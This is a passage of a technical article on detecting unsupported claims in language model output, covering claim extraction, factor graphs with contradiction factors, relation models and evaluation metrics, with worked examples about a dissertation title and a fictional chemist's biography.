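# Detecting unsupported claims in language model output with graphs and probabilistic inference

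## What an unsupported claim is, and why claims are judged together

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are correct, and one answer often mixes true and false statements. Researchers usually call the false or ungrounded statements hallucinations, and have built many automatic detectors for them. Most detectors check statements one at a time. A smaller group of methods links the statements to each other, to pieces of evidence or to repeated answers, and uses the resulting graph to compute a probability for each statement. Researchers still disagree about whether the graph improves detection enough to justify the extra computation.

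Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that Kalai completed it in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is correct, but the thesis dates from 2001 and is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". A single verdict of right or wrong on the whole sentence would either reject the correct university or accept the wrong year and title.

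For this reason, detectors usually work on claims. A claim is a short statement from a response that a reader can judge true or false on its own. GPT-4o's sentence contains three: that Kalai wrote the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, that Kalai completed it in 2002, and that it had the title quoted above. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls such units atomic facts and counts them in biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time. Sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. *JointCQ* (2025) defines a claim more narrowly, as a statement that explicitly presents verifiable facts, which excludes opinions. It also allows the verdict "unverifiable" in addition to "correct" and "hallucinated". A language model splits the response into claims, and it can make errors in this step too.

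### Four meanings of "supported"

A claim may be true, supported by outside evidence, faithful to a source that the user supplied, or consistent with the model's other answers to the same question. These are four separate properties, though people often treat them as one. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a document in the prompt lists 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true and an encyclopedia would support it, but it is unfaithful to the document. Now suppose the model receives the same prompt nine more times and copies 2001 from the document each time. "Founded in 1998" is then also inconsistent with the model's other answers, while "founded in 2001" is faithful and consistent but false and unsupported by outside evidence.

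A claim's truth can also differ from whether outside evidence supports it, though this happens less often. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage stating that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director, although a table on Wikipedia showed one award. A checker who found only the passage would mark a false claim as supported. Annotators made the opposite error with a claim that Zamfir Arbore held a post at *Românul*. They marked it as unsupported because his own page does not mention the post and they missed the page about *Românul*, which does. Min and colleagues therefore drop the idea of a single global truth and ask only whether a chosen knowledge source supports the claim.

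Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for text that conflicts with the prompt or with the model's training data. In its example, a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer was wrong, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it agreed with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, which would include it. "Unsupported claim" is a safer term. It means a claim that the chosen reference does not back, whether that reference is a source text, outside evidence or the model's other answers.

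Using the model's other answers as the reference requires no search engine. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three are wrong. A detector can tell that the model is guessing even without knowing this, because at most one of the dates can be right. Agreement between answers is much weaker evidence that they are right, because a model can repeat the same error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen more answers to each of a set of questions that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all fifteen had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Resampling from the same model will not expose such errors. In both model families they tested, self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as the models grew, while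 other errors became much rarer.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

One text entails another if its truth makes the other true, and contradicts the other if its truth makes the other false. If neither holds, the pair is neutral. "Kalai finished a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001" entails "Kalai finished a dissertation", contradicts "Kalai finished his only dissertation in 2002", and is neutral towards any claim about the dissertation's title. Entailment can hold in one direction only, since "Kalai finished a dissertation" does not entail anything about 2001. Contradiction always holds in both directions, and two texts that contradict each other can both be false. A relation model is a language model, often a small one trained for the purpose, that takes a pair of texts and returns one of these labels with a probability.

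Relations of this kind carry information that no single claim contains. The other two models in the dissertation test placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007. A reader who has never heard of Kalai can still tell that at least two of the three years, 2002, 2005 and 2007, are wrong. A checker that looks at each year separately cannot use this conflict.

There are other reasons to expect claims in a text to be supported or unsupported together. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were less often supported than early ones. They suggest that errors spread forward through the text, or that early claims, such as nationality, are more common in training data. Evidence can also conflict. *FACTSCORE* defines factual precision on the assumption that pieces of information in the knowledge source neither conflict nor overlap, but the passage about *Kick* breaks that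 assumption even within Wikipedia.

### Factor graphs

A factor graph represents such relations numerically. It has variables, here one for each claim, that can be true or false. It also has factors, which are tables that give a weight to each combination of values of one or more variables. A factor on one variable can hold the claim's own score, such as 0.7 for true and 0.3 for false. A factor on two variables can hold a relation between them. For a strict contradiction, the weight is 0 when both claims are true and 1 otherwise. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) adds variables for passages of retrieved text, so that a passage can also turn out to be wrong.

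To get a probability for one complete assignment of true and false, multiply the weights that all the factors give it, and divide by the total over all assignments:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{j} f_j(x),\qquad Z=\sum_{x}\prod_{j} f_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is an assignment, $f_j$ are the factors, and $Z$ is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior probability of a claim is the sum of $P(x)$ over every assignment in which the claim is true.

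Suppose that a detector has looked at two claims about the same person separately. "Born in 1950" got probability 0.7 and "born in 1952" got 0.6. These scores are already in trouble, since two claims that exclude each other cannot have probabilities that add up to 1.3, but a detector that scores claims separately will produce such pairs without noticing. Adding a strict contradiction factor gives this table:

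| Born in 1950 | Born in 1952 | Product of separate scores | Contradiction factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| false | false | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The weights add up to $Z = 0.58$. Each claim is true in only one possible row, so the posteriors are 0.28/0.58, or 0.48, for 1950 and 0.18/0.58, or 0.31, for 1952. Both are below the threshold of one half, so neither claim passes when they are judged together, though both would have passed if judged separately.

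Joint inference adds no new facts about the person here, only the constraint that the two years exclude each other. If the person really was born in 1950, that constraint has pushed a true claim below the threshold. When no factor connects two claims, the product splits into separate parts and each claim's posterior equals its own score, so joint inference can change a verdict only through links between claims.

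Two claims give four rows to add up, but thirty give more than a billion, so programs do not list them. Belief propagation instead computes the posteriors by passing messages along the graph's links. The results are exact if the graph has no loops and approximate if it does.

### Posterior probability and the most probable assignment

Another way to take an answer from the same table is to choose the most probable assignment, which is the row with the highest probability. Here that row makes "born in 1950" true and "born in 1952" false, and its probability is 0.28, compared with 0.18 and 0.12 for the other two possible rows. The 1950 claim is therefore true in the most probable assignment, although its posterior is below one half because the other two rows add up to 0.30.

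Both answers are valid, but they minimise different kinds of error. Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier explain this for labelling problems in general in *Joint Mode Estimation in Multi-Label Classification by Chaining*. The most probable assignment has the best chance of getting every label right at once, while labelling each claim by its own posterior gives the lowest expected number of wrong labels. In the birth-year case, the most probable assignment accepts 1950 and rejects 1952. It is entirely right with probability 0.48 and gives 0.83 wrong labels on average. Labelling each claim separately makes both false, which is entirely right with probability 0.21 and gives 0.79 wrong labels on average. Dembczyński and colleagues also note that the two answers coincide when the labels are independent, or when the most probable assignment has a probability of at least one half, slightly more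 than the 0.48 in this example.

The most probable assignment, usually called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) assignment, can differ from the most probable value of each variable even when every combination is possible. Koller's lecture slides *MAP Inference* give an example with two variables, whose four combinations have probabilities 0.04, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.30. The most probable combination, at 0.36, includes a value of the first variable that has a total probability of only 0.40. The advantage of the MAP assignment is that its values are consistent with each other, which may not be true if each is judged separately. For example, if three candidate birth years have equal scores and a factor requires exactly one of them to be right, each has a posterior of one third. A cutoff of one half then rejects all three, which the factor forbids.

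The posterior is the more natural choice for flagging doubtful claims, since it gives each claim a number that a user can use to rank claims or set a cutoff. Marinescu and colleagues count a claim as supported when its posterior is above one half. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cutoff but labels a claim "unverified" when its posterior is exactly one half. Neither of the two birth years counts as supported under either rule.

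How far a contradiction lowers the posteriors depends on the probability $p$ that the relation model gives it. Marinescu and colleagues replace the strict factor with one that assigns weight $1-p$ to the case in which both texts are true and weight $p$ to the other three. With $p = 0.9$, the posteriors in the example become 0.52 and 0.36, so the 1950 claim passes again. It drops below one half only when $p$ exceeds roughly 0.95. A modest change in one link can therefore reverse a verdict, at least for claims near the threshold.

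### Measuring a detector

In this example, a detector scores six claims, two of which are unsupported. It gives the unsupported claims suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and the four supported claims scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that a random unsupported claim gets a higher suspicion score than a random supported one. There are eight such pairs here, and the detector orders seven of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.88. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tan and colleagues report AUROC for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample. On self-consistent errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, near or below chance.

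Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags. Flagging the three most suspect claims in the example gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.80, and it depends on the threshold the user sets for flagging a claim. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, covers all thresholds and is about 0.83 in the example. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a detector that gives every item the same score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of errors, which is 0.33 here. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be impressive if 5% of claims were unsupported but poor if 60% were. Papers also differ in whether they treat the supported or the unsupported claims as the class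 to find, which changes both F1 and AUPRC.

A detector is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 100 claims a probability of 0.7, about 70 of them should be true; if only 55 are, it is overconfident. A detector can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability keeps the ranking, and therefore AUROC, the same, but makes calibrated probabilities too low. Calibration matters in a factor graph because the graph multiplies the scores it receives as if they were sound probabilities.

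Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that are supported, so it rates the response rather than the detector. GPT-4o's sentence about the dissertation scores 1/3. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies that score 66.7% and 10.0%, where an all-or-nothing grade would give both zero. A model can raise its factual precision by saying very little, so many papers also report F1@K. This combines factual precision with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a quota K and capped at 1. With a quota of 30, a response with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.60.

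### The rival: scoring each claim alone

The simpler approach has two main forms. In the form that uses outside evidence, a program retrieves a few passages for each claim and asks a language model whether they support it. The automatic version of *FACTSCORE* works this way. Marinescu and colleagues tested its prompt on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, and the prompt reached an F1 of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on which language model did the checking.

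Without outside evidence, a program can sample several answers and compute a claim's self-consistency, the share of answers that entail it. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) reports that this score outperformed all the earlier approaches it was compared with. Self-consistency is already a simple graph measure. If each answer is linked to every claim it entails, a claim's score is its number of links divided by the number of answers. To do better, a graph method has to use information from the rest of the graph. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), which compares many such scores, recommends a simple one as "a robust default over more complex methods" when cost matters as well as accuracy, and finds that five sampled answers are typically enough.

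Agnimo and colleagues give a reason not to set this bar too high. They tested 46 uncertainty scores, most of them computed without any reference text, on three small open models of the Llama 2 and Mistral generation. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied with the task and model, so a simple score that works well on biographies may do badly elsewhere.

The clearest advantage of checking claims one by one is that it takes fewer prompts. Marinescu and colleagues count a number of prompts proportional to the number of claims, while their fullest graph needs a prompt for every pair of claim and passage and for every pair of passages. For 20 claims and 40 passages, that is roughly 20 prompts against 2,400. The two approaches are also hard to compare fairly, because a graph that connects every claim to all 40 passages gives each claim far more evidence than a prompt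 with three passages does. The graph could therefore score higher even if the joint inference contributed nothing.

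## Splitting a response into claims

Detectors that judge claims one at a time and detectors that use a graph both start from a list of claims that a language model extracts from the response. Neither can flag an error that appears in none of these claims.

Extraction usually takes four steps, though some systems change the order or do several steps in one prompt. First, the model selects the sentences, or parts of sentences, that evidence could confirm or refute. It splits them into short statements. It then replaces pronouns, partial names and other references so that each statement makes sense by itself, a step called decontextualization. Finally, it merges duplicates.

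Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist: "Elena Varga was a brilliant Hungarian chemist, born in Szeged in 1921. The Szeged-born scientist taught at the university there and won a state prize in 1958, reportedly for her work on enzymes." Selection removes "brilliant", which is an opinion. Splitting and rewriting then give:

| | After splitting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elena Varga was Hungarian. | (unchanged) |
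| 2 | Elena Varga was a chemist. | (unchanged) |
| 3 | Elena Varga was born in Szeged. | (unchanged) |
| 4 | Elena Varga was born in 1921. | (unchanged) |
| 5 | The scientist was born in Szeged. | Elena Varga was born in Szeged. |
| 6 | The scientist taught at the university there. | Elena Varga taught at the university in Szeged. |
| 7 | She won a state prize in 1958. | Elena Varga won a state prize in 1958. |
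| 8 | The prize was reportedly for her work on enzymes. | Elena Varga's 1958 state prize was reportedly for her work on enzymes. |

Claims 3 and 5 are now identical, so merging them leaves seven claims. Claims 7 and 8 still overlap, because the rewriting step added the year to claim 8 to identify the prize. If Varga actually won the prize in 1957, both claims are false because of the same error.

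Claims with identical wording are easy to merge. Paraphrases are harder, and a reasonable test is whether each claim entails the other. Programs that look for duplicates only within a sentence also miss those that span sentences. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four extractors and removed 452 within-sentence duplicates from 73,681 claims. That check would have missed the repetition of Varga's birthplace, which appears in two sentences.

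A response has no single correct split into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method.

### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

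*FACTSCORE* (Min et al., 2023) set the pattern for later methods. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split biographies into claims, and human annotators revised the results. The ChatGPT biographies averaged 7.9 sentences and 34.7 claims. The prompt splits one sentence at a time and doesn't replace pronouns with names. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) quotes a claim that *FACTSCORE* extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty: "His notable film credits include The Game." The pronoun does little harm in *FACTSCORE*, which checks every claim against the Wikipedia article about the biography's subject, but it makes the claim useless as a search query.

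SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search, so the claims need full names. It uses the *FACTSCORE* prompt almost unchanged, then has a language model rewrite the vague references in each claim. A further step discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts and found that this step removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. Like *FACTSCORE*, SAFE extracts everything. Its output included "3.2 is a number" and four nested claims about a museum, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

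*VERISCORE* extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the modifiers needed to identify it. It keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." whole, whereas *FACTSCORE* would aim to split it into several claims. The prompt includes up to three sentences before the one being split and one after, so the model can resolve pronouns while extracting claims. In GPT-4's responses, *VERISCORE* found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in creative stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses *VERISCORE* as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

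Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, adds a check for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields or that each benefited in one. Claimify uses a language model to judge whether readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. It puts information that the sentence only implies in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because inferred content is less reliable than stated content.

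Metropolitansky and Larson tested the extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to grade them. They broke each sentence into pieces of information, then counted how many checkable pieces appeared in the claims and how many uncheckable pieces were left out.

| Extractor | Claims | Entailed by the source text | Checkable pieces covered | Uncheckable pieces kept out |
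|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

Claimify and this test have the same designers, but they checked samples by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. *VERISCORE*'s low coverage is the most important result here because it seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' own evaluation, in which three annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The annotators were choosing between two lists, and SAFE's lists were full of opinions and trivia, so they could easily prefer *VERISCORE*'s list even if it left out nearly half of what should be checked.

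### Triples as claims

Some systems write claims as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Elena Varga, born in, Szeged). Triples that share a subject or object form a knowledge graph, whose links represent relations between entities such as people and places. These links don't show whether one claim supports or contradicts another, so a knowledge graph is not by itself a factor graph.

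*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt to build the whole graph and identify which expressions refer to the same person or thing. A relation model then estimates the probability that each triple is inconsistent with the source text, and the system flags the response if any of these probabilities is above one half. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt to list the entities in the response, a second to list the relations between them, and a third to write the triples for each sentence. It reuses the entity and relation lists when extracting triples from the model's other answers to the same question. This keeps "member of" in one answer from becoming "belonged to" in the next, so triples are easy to count and match.

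Triples are a poor fit for qualified statements. The triple (Elena Varga, won, state prize) has no place for 1958 or for "reportedly". A second triple, (state prize, awarded in, 1958), gives the year but leaves out Varga. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) extends *GraphEval* by extracting triples from the source as well as the answer, and is exploring short sentences as an alternative for more complex relations. The extraction prompt in *TriQua* (2026) allows triples for simple facts and other formats for the rest.

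### How small a claim should be

Splitting a response into small claims shows where an error is. When Sawczyn and colleagues gave a correcting model the individual facts their detector had flagged, factual content rose by 35.5% over the baseline, compared with 10.6% when the model received flagged sentences. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* also finds that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences.

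But a small claim can lose context it needs. Gunjal and Durrett use a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that mentions a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships", a page about someone else with the same name can support it. They tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% without added context, and three ways of adding context raised it to between 73.4% and 76.2%. On unsupported claims, accuracy was only 22.4% without added context and 38.8% with the best method, so most unsupported claims were still missed.

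Adding context freely gave the highest overall accuracy, but 56% of the 25 claims rewritten this way contained unnecessary detail. Gunjal and Durrett's method first asks a model whether several people share the name and what would tell them apart, then adds only that detail. This cut the figure to 24%. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on the model's knowledge of people with that name, so the added detail may be false.

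In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting a text into claims improves the verdict on the whole text. They split four sets of texts with several prompts, retrieved evidence for each claim and combined the claims' scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. They also checked each text without splitting it. Some of their results are below, given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and on unsupported texts. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50.

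| Texts | Checker | Not split | VeriScore prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

AlignScore, the weakest checker, gained a little from the finer split. MiniCheck, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model, lost almost nine points on the short Wikipedia claims, which it already checked well without splitting. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a checker has accuracy $A(k)$ on text of complexity $k$. Checking the whole text, of complexity $k_o$, succeeds at a rate of $A(k_o)(1-e_r)$, where $e_r$ is the error from retrieval. Checking pieces of lower complexity $k_d$ succeeds at a rate of $A(k_d)(1-E)$, where $E$ combines the errors from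 splitting and from all the separate retrievals. With invented values of 5% for $e_r$ and 20% for $E$, splitting raises the success rate of a weak checker, with accuracy of 60% on whole texts and 80% on pieces, from 57% to 64%. It lowers the success rate of a strong checker, with accuracies of 85% and 90%, from 81% to 72%.

Hu and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the length of the texts, though they did not measure the error terms. When they added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim, MiniCheck's losses from splitting turned into gains of a point or less. They also joined between one and nine sentences and asked for a fixed number of claims. F1 was always highest when there were no more claims than sentences. *FACTSCORE* extracts far more claims than that from ChatGPT's biographies. Revising the split can repair some of the damage. When a model checked the *FACTSCORE*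 split of the ChatGPT answers for omissions, vagueness and fragments, and revised it, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting a text into claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. The evaluation uses a strict rule that accepts a text only if every claim in it passes. If a checker accepts each true claim with probability 0.95 and its mistakes are independent, a text of four true claims passes with probability 0.81 and a text of nine with probability 0.63.

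Later work tries to adapt the splitting to the checker and the evidence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that a checker's confidence tracks its accuracy across claim sizes, and uses that confidence to guide how far to split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to do the splitting. The model reached the best average balanced accuracy over six settings, 71.4%, when paired with the checker it was trained for. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses a prompt to rate how much a sentence would gain from splitting, so that simple sentences can stay whole.

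The evidence supplied with each claim seems to matter at least as much as the claim's size. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When each smaller claim came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. A graph that links each claim to the passages relevant to it is closer to the first setup.

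These experiments mostly score one verdict per text, so they provide little evidence about whether splitting helps locate errors. If the pattern in Hu and colleagues' results holds for the much stronger models of 2026, splitting will rarely improve the verdict on a short text. A graph method still needs small claims, because each link applies to a whole claim and can't single out part of it. For example, if "Kalai wrote the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002" is one claim, a contradiction about the year also lowers the probability of the correct university.

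### How extraction errors reach the graph

In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu and colleagues use one language model prompt to split the response into claims and another to replace pronouns and incomplete names. The graph then contains only the text of the resulting claims, so any extraction error carries over into the inference.

A lost qualifier can create a false contradiction. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence in which John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast on electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search then finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI, the relation model will report a contradiction, even though this evidence is consistent with the original sentence. The resulting factor lowers the claim's posterior and, through the claim's links, can shift the posteriors of other claims. The extraction prompt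 in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) includes instructions to keep dates, quantities, negation and the period a statement covers, which help prevent this error. It also includes an instruction to drop hedges, which would turn "reportedly for her work on enzymes" into an unqualified statement about why Varga won.

A duplicate counts twice. Take again the two conflicting birth years, with separate scores of 0.7 for 1950 and 0.6 for 1952 and posteriors of 0.48 and 0.31. Suppose the extractor lists the 1952 claim twice in different words, and each copy gets the score 0.6 and its own strict contradiction with 1950. The posterior for 1950 becomes

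$$\frac{0.7\times 0.4^2}{0.7\times 0.4^2+0.3}=\frac{0.112}{0.412}\approx 0.27$$

and each 1952 copy rises to 0.44, although there is no new evidence. A factor that forces the copies to agree does not solve the problem. It gives 0.42 for 1950 and 0.40 for 1952, because the graph still multiplies in the same score twice. Only merging the copies brings back 0.48 and 0.31.

If the extractor omits a claim, the graph has no variable for it, so the system can't flag it. If errors are as common in the checkable information that *VERISCORE* missed as in the rest, about 44% of the errors in answers like Copilot's would go undetected, however good the inference. Omitting a claim also removes evidence about other claims. If the extractor skips one of two conflicting birth years, the system misses the conflict and leaves the other year's score unchanged.

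Trivial claims distort the measurement of the response itself, because factual precision gives every claim equal weight. Suppose Varga was in fact born in 1920 and won the prize in 1957, and the rest of the biography is correct. Claims 4, 7 and 8 are then unsupported, so factual precision is 4/7, or 0.57, with the duplicate birthplace merged. Keeping the duplicate raises it to 5/8, or 0.63. Merging the duplicate but splitting "Elena Varga was born in Szeged" further, to add "Elena Varga existed", "Elena Varga was born" and "Szeged is a place", raises precision to 7/10, or 0.70, although the text is unchanged. F1@K rises even more, from 0.57 to 0.82 with a quota of seven, because the trivial claims also count toward the quota.

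Metropolitansky and Larson do not evaluate how small claims are, partly because splitting has no clear stopping point. For example, a claim about California's ban on plastic bags can always yield "California exists". Hu and colleagues mention one remedy, a 2024 method called CORE, which keeps only a core set of informative claims after splitting. Using the same extractor for every model being compared also helps, but a model whose sentences split into more trivial claims still has an advantage.

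## Linking claims and evidence into a graph

Once a program has a list of claims, it has to decide which texts to link and what each link means. Four kinds of link are common. The examples below use the fictional chemist Elena Varga, who, according to her biography, was born in 1921 and won a state prize in 1958.

| Link | Example | What it implies about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment or contradiction | "Varga was born in 1921" contradicts "Varga was born in 1920" | The two claims cannot both be true |
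| Deduction | "Varga was 36 or 37 when she won the prize" follows from the two dates | The conclusion is true if both dates are |
| Containment | The third of ten sampled answers includes "Varga was born in Szeged" | Nothing directly; the answer is one vote for the claim |
| Similarity | "Varga taught in Szeged" and "Varga never taught in Szeged" share most of their words | Nothing |

Entailment and contradiction links translate directly into factors. A deduction link records that the response derives one statement from others, usually several. If a premise is false, the conclusion loses its justification but may still be true. For example, if Varga had been born in 1920 and won the prize in 1957, both dates in the response would be wrong, but she would still have been 36 or 37 when she won. Methods that remove flawed reasoning steps use deduction links to find everything that depends on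 those steps.

Finding containment links usually takes a relation model too, since answers word the same claim differently.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Similarity links take the least computation. A small model called an encoder turns each text into a vector. The program then links two texts if the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts, is above some threshold.

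A text can have a high cosine similarity to its own negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined an automatic check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changes its meaning. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Replacing "withhold" with "administer" reverses it, but the two versions had a similarity of 0.96, far above the check's threshold of 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about whether funding "may be available" produced a sentence with a similarity of 0.98 to the original.

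A single word can often reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all the words. In Frias's test sentences, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full paraphrases about 6%, so a score that mostly tracks wording rates the reversals as more similar to the original than the paraphrases. The vectors do contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. But a program that links texts can't be limited to pairs with equal overlap.

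Model errors are hard to catch this way because they often stay close to the source. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set a detector's threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers, then counted how many correct answers it also flagged. The detector flagged no correct answers when the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, but it flagged all of the correct answers when ChatGPT had written the hallucinations. Similarity alone and a small relation model did just as badly. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the answers directly, flagged only 7% of the correct ones, but it also caught fewer hallucinations (67%). Similarity set to catch the same 67% would still have flagged about 78% of the correct answers.

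### How a relation model labels a pair

The task of labelling a pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral is called natural language inference, or NLI. The model takes a premise, here usually a passage, and a hypothesis, here usually a claim. A relation model of the BERT type, a family of small models that read text without generating it, computes a score $z$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

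$$p_{\text{label}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{label}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}+e^{z_{\text{neu}}}+e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

A softmax converts scores of 2 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A large language model can also assign these labels when prompted. Marinescu and colleagues prompt a model this way and use the probability it gave to the word "entailment" or "contradiction" when it wrote its answer.

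*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which checks scientific claims against retrieved sentences, stores the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral for each pair, because a sentence that entails a claim with probability 0.95 supports it much more than one that does so with probability 0.60. Marinescu and colleagues keep only the most likely label and its probability, and add no factor if that label is neutral. With three labels, however, the most likely one can have a probability below one half. If it is contradiction at 0.45, their factor gives a weight of 0.55 to both texts being true and 0.45 to every other combination, so the predicted contradiction slightly raises the claim's posterior probability. Dropping links whose label has a probability below one half would avoid this.

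### False contradictions

Relation models learn mostly from pairs of texts about the same person, object or event. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) points out that most retrieved passages, by contrast, have nothing to do with the claim. If a search for Elena Varga finds a painter of the same name who was born in Debrecen, a model that assumes there is only one Elena Varga will report a contradiction with her birth in Szeged, although the correct label is neutral. The paper's test set for this error contains 1,143 pairs of claims and Wikipedia sentences, with human labels for whether the two concern the same thing.

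When a program compares every claim with every passage, even a low error rate can give many claims a false contradiction. Suppose the relation model wrongly labels 1% of unrelated pairs as contradictions, and that these errors are independent. A claim compared with three unrelated passages has a 3% chance of getting at least one false contradiction. With 50 unrelated passages, the chance is 39%.

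*Atomic-SNLI* (2026) measured how errors add up in a related setting, where a relation model labels each fact in a statement and simple logical rules combine the labels. The system found 91% of entailed statements with one fact but only 21% of those with three, because missing one fact means missing the whole statement. Precision on contradictions fell from 94% to 71%, because one fact wrongly labeled as a contradiction makes the whole statement count as contradicted. A factor graph is less brittle because several strong entailments can outweigh one false contradiction, though this doesn't help a claim whose only link is the false one.

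### Unreliable probabilities, order and length

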